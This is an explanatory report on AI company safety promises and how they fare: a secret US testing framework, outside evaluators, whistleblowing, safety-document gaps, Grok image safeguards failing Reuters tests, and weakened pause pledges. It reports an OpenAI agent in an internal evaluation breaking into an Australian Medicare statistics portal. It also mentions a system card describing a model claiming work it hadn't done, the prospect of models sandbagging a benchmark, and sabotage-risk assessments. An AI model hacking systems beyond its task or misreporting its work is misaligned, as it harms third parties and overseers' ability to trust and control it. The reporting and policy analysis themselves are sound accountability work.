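The administration finished the framework on time but declined to release it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are subject to the review, had already commented on a draft. They asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of product versions) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's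 *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or disclose who took part. OpenAI is known to have taken part only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had submitted its Astra model. He called the process "productive".

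Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argued on the nonprofit's behalf that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products without any oversight. The first batch of documents ran to 132 pages, and *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly all of the substance blacked out. On October 30 the government withheld everything else it had found, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

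The government did have to describe the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examines those descriptions. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. In another 28 records, the earliest from June 25, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release. It therefore began clearing partners about five weeks before the framework was finished. The government said it withheld these records because the partner names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that the companies proposed their own customers as partners.

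The government's main argument for secrecy is that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That argument is plausible for the benchmark, since anyone who knew the test could train a model to underperform on it. It seems weaker for the number of models reviewed. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some review before release is reasonable, but notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds with classified methods of assessment. She proposes yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. By her count, about 100 organizations have access to restricted models, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

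### Third-party evaluators

Private evaluators work on terms that the companies set. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked about testing before the release of each company's most capable public model, and the answers give the clearest picture of those terms:

| Company | Outside testers it named | Deepest access it reported | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, UK institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Model without safety training or filters; visible reasoning if needed | Results from before release need OpenAI's approval |
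| Anthropic | UK institute | No answer | Testers may publish after company review |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Model without safety training or filters | No answer |
| Z.ai | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The institute also listed deeper kinds of access as options, such as direct access to the weights or the ability to retrain the model without safety checks. No company reported giving an evaluator either of these. Only two companies stated how long their testers had continuous access, and both answered more than two weeks but not more than three. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all capped the number of queries testers could make, but set the cap higher than for ordinary customers.

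Testing can also come too late for some risks. OpenAI reported that outside testers finished only after staff across the company had started using the model. This is a problem if the danger comes from internal use, such as a model that could sabotage the company's research. OpenAI itself described internal use as a source of risk once models become very good at hacking. Google DeepMind acknowledged very minor changes between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released, but its model card summary did not mention them.

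METR has more freedom to publish than most outside evaluators. It released its own report on an OpenAI model after the company had reviewed the text, and noted that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. However, METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, despite having early access. OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and to a pilot project in which METR regularly assesses the risks that AI will automate AI research and that people will lose control of AI. Regular assessments may well suit those risks better than a rushed test before each release, but they mean the public can't assume METR has tested every flagship model.

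METR also reviewed a pilot report that Anthropic published in October 2025 on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low, and METR agreed. This kind of review can expose bad reasoning, and it gives companies that expect it a reason to write more careful reports. But the reviewer relies heavily on facts that the company supplies, so it can't really confirm that staff followed the procedures in the report.

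### Why it matters who pays

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR and the two government institutes, which are among its outside testers, had no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as having no governance ties, but did not include them in the other two categories. It gives all its testers free credits to run its models, which it does not regard as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators and says the payments never depend on their conclusions.

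No evidence has emerged that any of these evaluators softened a finding for money, but there is strong evidence from another field that auditors do this when the companies they audit choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a randomized trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired its own auditor.

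The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers moved about half of them to a new system, while the rest went on hiring and paying their own auditors. In the new system, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers remeasured the pollution at a random sample of sites, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

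Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. The reduction was modest, but more honest reports were enough to produce it without any change to the pollution limits or penalties.

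The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat measurements. The regulator could also penalize a plant based on an honest report. A bad result from a voluntary AI test carries no such penalty, so honest testing might do less to change how AI companies behave. Engineers can measure smoke from a chimney twice and expect similar numbers, but AI testers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

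With those limits in mind, private AI testing looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. The companies choose their testers, set the terms and sometimes pay them, and nobody systematically repeats a sample of the tests. A nonprofit that takes no money from the companies avoids part of the problem, but a company that dislikes its findings can stop inviting it. The government institutes have independent funding, but they also need the companies' permission to test an unreleased model.

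### Auditors and incident investigations

External auditors would be well suited to confirm that a company does what its framework describes, but so far such audits are mostly still planned. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with committing to third-party audits, but it recommends that Google DeepMind set up an independent audit and that Meta create a way to audit its framework. The September 2026 accord also calls for external audits.

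A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further. According to Transformer, CAISI would license and oversee auditors, and every frontier company would need one, though it could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors. But if companies could still choose among the licensed auditors and pay them directly, the bill would leave in place the arrangement that produced the false reports in Gujarat.

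Outside investigations start after something has gone wrong. METR investigated a July 2026 hack that involved OpenAI and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators can learn things from such an incident that no test before release would reveal, because the failure happened under real conditions. But the most useful evidence, such as logs of what an AI system did and messages between staff, belongs to the companies. A nonprofit has no power to demand it and can publish only what its agreement with the companies allows.

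Outsiders also need to know that there is something to investigate. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify anyone outside the company when a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities in some such cases. Outsiders could therefore never learn of a near miss that happens entirely inside a company.

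### Staff who report concerns

Employees are in the best position to notice that a colleague skipped a required test. They don't need to negotiate access, although many see only their own part of the work. But the company pays them and can fire them. What they can safely tell others depends largely on their contracts, the company's whistleblowing policy and the law.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their policies on reporting concerns. Anthropic updated its policy in February 2026, giving staff a way to ask informally whether something might violate its safety framework. Meta publishes only a summary of its policy, in its code of conduct. All three policies cover breaches of the company's safety framework and protect people who report in good faith, even if they are mistaken.

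Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that their policies also cover misleading communications to outsiders and gaps between public claims and internal practice. OpenAI did not select that option. A broken voluntary promise fits this category best, particularly if the promise was never part of the company's safety framework.

Contracts can matter as much as company policies in whether staff disclose safety concerns. Anthropic reported that its agreements contain no confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter such disclosures. OpenAI's confidentiality clauses can restrict some public disclosures, but they don't apply to internal reports or reports to regulators. The exception for regulators is less useful when a commitment is voluntary, because a regulator may have no rule to apply.

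Meta is developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of its framework, anonymously if they choose. The reports will ultimately go to its chief AI officer, who may well be responsible for the decision an employee wants to question. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but judged that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

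Some employees have spoken publicly anyway. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people at AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. CBS News reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. Their warnings were about where the technology is heading. In the remarks CBS News quoted, neither man accused a company of skipping a test or breaking a specific promise.

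## Where has practice been shown to differ from the promise?

Anyone outside the companies could notice most of the documented gaps. Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model in 2025 without the usual safety document, and in early 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok was still producing sexualized images after its owners announced curbs. Two other cases are harder to judge. OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, but it isn't clear that OpenAI had promised to tell anyone. OpenAI also told Canadian ministers that it had loosened its rule for alerting police, but no outsider has published a check of that. Of these cases, only the Grok one involved outsiders testing a company's fix and publishing the results.

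### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report on each significant new public release. At the 2024 Seoul summit it promised to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators where appropriate, and to disclose how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part. Governments were putting little pressure on Google by the time it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI two months earlier, and the Paris summit was over.

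On April 9, 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, anyone could use the model for free from the first day, and Google had published nothing about its safety testing. PauseAI campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, so its reading of the promises is not neutral, but its dates fit with Fortune's reporting.

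Google's head of product for Gemini explained this to the news site TechCrunch on April 3 by saying the release was "experimental". The White House wording makes no exception for experiments. Whether it covers a model depends on whether the release is public and how powerful the model is. Google was advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", so it would be hard to argue that the model fell below the industry frontier.

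Google published a short model card almost a month after the release. On April 28 it added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them, and in May it said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. Google published more reports by June, but PauseAI found that none of them named the testers or stated whether any government had been involved.

On August 29, 2025, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, published a letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The letter, included in PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), calls the model's release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories complained that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. TIME reported that they also wanted a timeline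 for Google to publish safety evaluations of future models.

In a statement quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the British institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This answered the question about government involvement five months after the release. But the statement didn't specify when the institute had tested the model, and the institute had not had access before the release, although the Seoul text promises testing "before deploying".

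PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of the Seoul commitment on testing by publishing its results late, and explicitly broke the one on transparency by not disclosing whether governments took part. The first accusation is weaker because the Seoul text sets no date for publishing test results. The second seems well founded, at least until August, because Google declined to answer when asked directly. Google has improved somewhat since then, naming three outside testers of a later model in 2026, although it did so in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

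### OpenAI's GPT-4.1

OpenAI had made the same promise to the White House. On April 14, 2025, it released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get its own card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

OpenAI has a better defense than Google. The July 2023 White House promise covers only models beyond the industry frontier, and OpenAI claimed only that GPT-4.1 beat some of its own existing models on certain tests, mostly in programming. It probably didn't break that promise. Whether it broke the Seoul commitment is less clear, since that wording also covers models that match the most advanced ones. Either way, OpenAI skipped the safety report that, according to TechCrunch, typically accompanies its releases.

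The pressure on OpenAI came from AI researchers, who accused it of lowering its transparency standards. When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems acknowledged that the model raised substantial safety considerations but maintained that they differed from those of a frontier model. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety evaluations more often. This is a concession, but a web page that OpenAI updates when it chooses is not equivalent to a report released with the model. No outsider seems to have compared the hub with such reports.

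The case also shows that much depends on who decides what "frontier" means. OpenAI decided after the release whether its own model qualified, and nobody was responsible for reviewing that decision.

### xAI's Grok 4

xAI never signed the White House commitments, but it signed the Seoul ones, which include the same practice of public reporting. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, its most advanced model, without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on July 17. No government seems to have objected. The complaints came from researchers at rival companies, among them Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who wrote that Google and OpenAI had "issues" of their own but "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings". xAI, he added, did not.

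Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, came closest to giving a company explanation when he called it "false" that xAI had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism also reported that an anonymous researcher had tried the model and found "no meaningful safety guardrails". Both claims could be true, since a company can test a model for dangerous capabilities and still release it with weak safeguards. Without a published document, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had skipped the tests or run them without publishing a report.

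xAI did publish a card in the end. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, about five weeks after Nolan's article, and the company published a new version of its safety framework around the same time. The reaction was poor. The blog post AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* singled out the framework's test for whether a model is safe enough to release, as far as loss of control is concerned. The test was that the model should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. The critic argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehavior that could lead to a catastrophe.

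To limit misuse, xAI had said that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it is supposed to refuse. An edit to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not state whether Grok 4 had met this limit. This is a more basic problem than a badly chosen benchmark, because outsiders cannot check whether a company kept to its own limit if the company does not publish the result.

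The practice then lapsed again. In April 2026 xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three months later the company, by then named SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 with no system card and no safety benchmarks, according to the trade site Forkast. Forkast compared this with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model claiming to have done work it hadn't done. Companies may choose not to publish system cards partly to avoid that kind of embarrassment.

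### The curbs on Grok's images

Around the new year of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered that a new feature of Grok, made by his company xAI, would alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them. On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's X account promising that the company was "urgently fixing" lapses in its safeguards. Unlike the promises companies made at the White House or Seoul, this one was made during a scandal and concerned a single product, and anyone with an account could test it.

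Regulators in several countries were applying pressure, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation (The Independent, *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*). xAI called the problem an "isolated" lapse, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Later in January, X announced new restrictions on Grok's public output.

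Reuters then tested the restrictions. Nine of its reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and asked for sexualized versions, adding made-up details such as that the person had not consented or was especially vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%), according to Android Headlines' account of the investigation, *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. On February 3, after a second round, Reuters reported that Grok still produced such images when users warned it that the subjects did not consent (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026).

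The one improvement the reporters found was that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualized pictures, according to the Irish Examiner's copy of the article, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The chatbot itself still complied with requests for them. X had announced curbs on public output, so it could argue that it did roughly what it announced. But the earlier promise was to fix the safeguards, and keeping the pictures out of public view does not protect the person in the photograph from the user who requested them.

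The safeguards failed in 45 of Reuters's 55 attempts (82%), which is very strong evidence that the fix was incomplete. The figure does not estimate how often ordinary users got such images, because Reuters chose the prompts to find out whether the safeguards would fail. There was also no matching test from before the curbs, so we can't tell how much they reduced the problem. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank analysis from the same weeks that is consistent with the Reuters result. Most of the user-generated Grok content the think tank examined showed nudity or sexual activity.

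Reuters needed only nine people, their own photographs and normal access to the product. Outsiders could run this kind of check on many promises about how a public chatbot behaves, and repeat it every few months.

### The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI had promised the White House that it would work toward sharing information about AI risks with governments and other companies. Neither that promise nor the Seoul promise clearly required it to tell a foreign government about a particular incident, so the case is stronger evidence of a gap in the promises than of a broken promise. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify a government.

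The incident began early on the morning of June 19, 2026, Australian time, during an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI had asked an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

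OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on September 10. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) reports that this was 84 days after the break-in and that OpenAI discovered the incident on August 11. So the agent's actions went unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about them for another 30 before telling anyone in Australia. The common complaint that the company waited three months combines these two periods. Only the 30-day delay bears on information sharing. The 54 days before it were a failure of monitoring, which is arguably more worrying.

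OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Agency staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office learned of the incident. The agency was responsible for that part of the delay, though a notice sent to a public inbox was always likely to be handled slowly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable and said the company took "way too long".

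OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A few days of checking would be reasonable, because OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of past agent runs and had to work out what had happened. It's harder to see why it had to finish checking before giving a first warning. It could have told the agency about the hole in the agency's server and sent the details later. OpenAI more or less conceded this on September 28, when it apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

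OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the Australian government reported nothing to contradict this. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologized again before a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal safeguards. No outsider has publicly confirmed that those safeguards work.

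The full government review might have settled some of this, but the government released only the recommendations. Albanese accepted all 18 on November 10. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one is that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Albanese went further in public, promising legislation, planned for 2027, that would make reporting mandatory and give a regulator the power to impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law. Until one passes, reporting in Australia remains voluntary.

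### OpenAI's rule for alerting police

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content but had not told the police. According to AsiaOne's *Canadian officials express disappointment to OpenAI representatives in wake of school shooting* (2026), the company had considered telling them but decided that the account did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm.

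Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety officials to Ottawa on February 24. Ministers left disappointed, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Two days later OpenAI wrote to the ministers that it had made its threshold for referring users to police "more flexible", so that staff could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company said it would have reported Van Rootselaar's account under the new rule.

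OpenAI's letter dates the change to "several months ago", before the meeting with ministers and quite possibly before the shooting, so the ministers don't appear to have prompted it. Global News asked the company exactly when it had made the change and got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, 2026). If OpenAI loosened the rule in the autumn of 2025, it had the new standard while the banned account was still in its records, and it apparently didn't go back and apply the standard to that account.

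After pressure from the ministers, OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, and to improve its detection of banned users who return, because Van Rootselaar had opened a second account. After a call with Sam Altman in March, Solomon announced that Altman had also agreed to review old flagged cases under the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described the call but did not specifically confirm the review. The review is the promise most likely to turn up another dangerous user, and the only public evidence that Altman agreed to it is Solomon's account of the call.

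In April Solomon announced that one outside body, Canada's AI Safety Institute, had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The institute does not appear to have published the report. Reading the protocols would confirm that the new rule exists, but to learn whether staff follow it, the institute would also need to see flagged accounts and what reviewers decided about each.

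British Columbia has had less success. In February, its privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about the company's policies and practices and its applications' interactions with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI is now challenging that order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province has also sued OpenAI, and the province's attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

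Without the chat logs, only OpenAI and perhaps the police can check the company's central claim, that the new rule would have caught this user. OpenAI may have reasonable grounds for refusing to share the logs, since they are private and victims' families are suing it.

### Why these cases can't give a rate of breach

The cases fall into a few types, and some belong to more than one.

| Case | Type of gap | Latest known position |
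|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late, then partial | Google confirmed British testing in August 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | Partial, if the promise applied | General evaluations page, but no system card planned |
| Grok 4 | Late, then reversed | No card at the launch of Grok 4.5 |
| Grok images | Partial | Public account improved, chatbot still complied |
| Medicare portal | Late, with no clear promise | Reporting law planned for 2027 |
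| Police referrals | Not checkable by the public so far | Canadian institute has the protocols |

The pause pledges that several companies have since weakened are also reversals, though of a written policy.

These cases don't show whether AI companies break their promises often or rarely. To calculate a rate, we would need a list of every occasion on which a promise came due, and no such list exists. We would also need to agree on what counts as a breach. Whether the GPT-4.1 case counts depends on the definition of "frontier", and counting the Medicare delay means holding OpenAI to a promise it probably never made.

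The bigger problem is that outsiders notice some breaches much more easily than others. Suppose companies failed to publish ten safety documents and skipped ten internal tests, and outsiders noticed nine of the missing documents but only one of the skipped tests. A reader of the public record would wrongly conclude that the companies were much better at testing than at publishing. The real record looks similar, with three of the six cases about missing documents and none about stolen model weights or a skipped test.

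Some incidents become known only because a company searches for them. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own records after its agents had breached Hugging Face, and in September it disclosed six more incidents of unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models. It also committed to publishing such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that never ran such a search would have fewer incidents on record but might well be less safe. A rise in reported incidents over the next year could therefore mean worse behavior or just better searching.

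Someone could calculate a compliance rate for safety documents alone, but they would have to list every major release since 2023 with the date its system card appeared, and decide whether models like GPT-4.1 count as major releases.

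## What happened to these practices when the US government stopped pressing?

After January 2025, companies kept publishing safety frameworks and letting government testers examine their models, and both practices spread. Companies no longer had a legal duty to send safety test results to the US government, and four of the leading ones weakened their promises to stop work on a model that became too dangerous. Anthropic cites the political climate as one reason for weakening its promise. But competition and new laws were also changing how companies behaved at the time, so it's hard to tell how much the loss of government pressure mattered.

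### What Trump revoked

The White House commitments included no legal duty to report, but Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, did. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to report what they were training or planning to train, how they protected the process, who held the model weights, and how the model had done in red-teaming.

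A company that in July 2023 had only promised to red-team its models therefore had to show the government its results. But the duty was narrow, and probably very few models had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the rule.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and his administration ended the requirement to share test results. KSL describes this as part of a wider shift in federal policy from oversight toward rapid growth. The 2023 commitments stayed in place because neither Trump nor the companies withdrew them.

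The promises stayed the same, but the federal pressure behind them was gone until Trump's testing order of June 2, 2026. That period allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Its starting date is blurred because the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, which gave companies time to prepare.

### Which practices lasted

| Practice | Around January 2025 | Latest position, up to mid-2026 |
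|---|---|---|
| Reporting training runs and test results to the government | Legal duty for the largest models | No federal duty |
| Government testing before release | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements with those two, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Published safety frameworks | 9 of 16 Seoul signatories by the February deadline | 12 of 20 signatories in December 2025 |
| System cards | Usual at the leading companies, with gaps | Still usual, but late or missing for several important models |
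| Pause pledges | In the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from February in Meta's | Weaker at all four |
| Web pages recording commitments | Anthropic listed its White House commitments | Anthropic deleted entries, then promised a new section |

Government testing is the clearest case of a practice continuing after the pressure that produced it eased. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the testing institute under Trump. The three newer agreements came only weeks before his June order, so companies may have signed them partly because they could already see pressure returning. Companies also benefit from the testing, since government testers have classified knowledge that companies can't easily get by hiring.

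Some reporting continued voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, included a promise to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the same document that the policy helped satisfy its White House and Seoul commitments.

Safety frameworks became more common and more detailed. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, either new or updated. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and models that only staff use. Meta's explains in more detail how the company identifies risks.

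Meta also rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's index. Its score of 1.32 would have put it fourth in the December 2025 edition too, so it did not rise only because xAI and Z.ai fell. Meta could move up while weakening its pause pledge because the index also grades many other things.

The institute linked the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as explaining how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

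Splitting their documents in this way lets companies rewrite their voluntary policies without changing the parts the law requires. Companies could therefore keep publishing more and longer frameworks while making fewer promises beyond their legal duties.

The effect on system cards is harder to judge. Google, OpenAI and xAI all released important models without one in 2025, but there were also many gaps before Trump took office. Nobody has compared how late the cards were before and after he took office.

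In March 2025, about six weeks after the revocation, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had deleted several White House commitments from its website without announcing it. The Midas Project had noticed the deletion. The deleted commitments included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the promises and that its website still reflected its work on them. It offered to add a section showing where that work matched the commitments.

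The deletion didn't break a promise, because no commitment requires a company to keep such a page. But under disclosure-based scoring, a company can lose points by deleting a page even if it changes nothing else. In a paper published later in 2025, Wang and colleagues praised a page where Anthropic listed its actions next to each commitment. This suggests the company followed through, unless they had read the page before the deletion.

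### How OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals

Under its first framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking safeguards into account. It would release only models that scored medium or below, and continue developing only those that scored high or below (OpenAI, 2023).

In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced those scores with two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 score also accounted for safeguards, but the old rule set a limit on the remaining risk, whereas the new one lets OpenAI judge how much is acceptable.

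The framework still commits OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical threshold, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also decides when the halt ends.

The most disputed addition was a clause on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI repeated these conditions in its announcement, but Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements".

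The condition about staying more protective means the clause alone can't start a race to the bottom between two companies that both adopt it. If one lowered its safeguards to just above the other's, the other could not use the clause to go lower, because its rival would have the better safeguards. The danger is a third developer with hardly any safeguards, since OpenAI could then drop most of its own and still be more careful than that developer. The limit on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself.

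### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company publicly promised that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the company to put the next level's safeguards in place before its models became dangerous enough to need them.

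Anthropic's wording on pausing was still strong in May 2025. It wrote that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a case to the US government for regulation.

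*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces that exception to the 2023 policy. At that point it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, while Biden was still president.

Anthropic kept one expensive promise after the US government stopped pressing. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including software filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But in the same month it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with regular access to them. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and that few employees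 could steal a model.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are now in the industry list, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new policy drops the pledge to pause. Anthropic had also promised security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state, but that is now only a recommendation.

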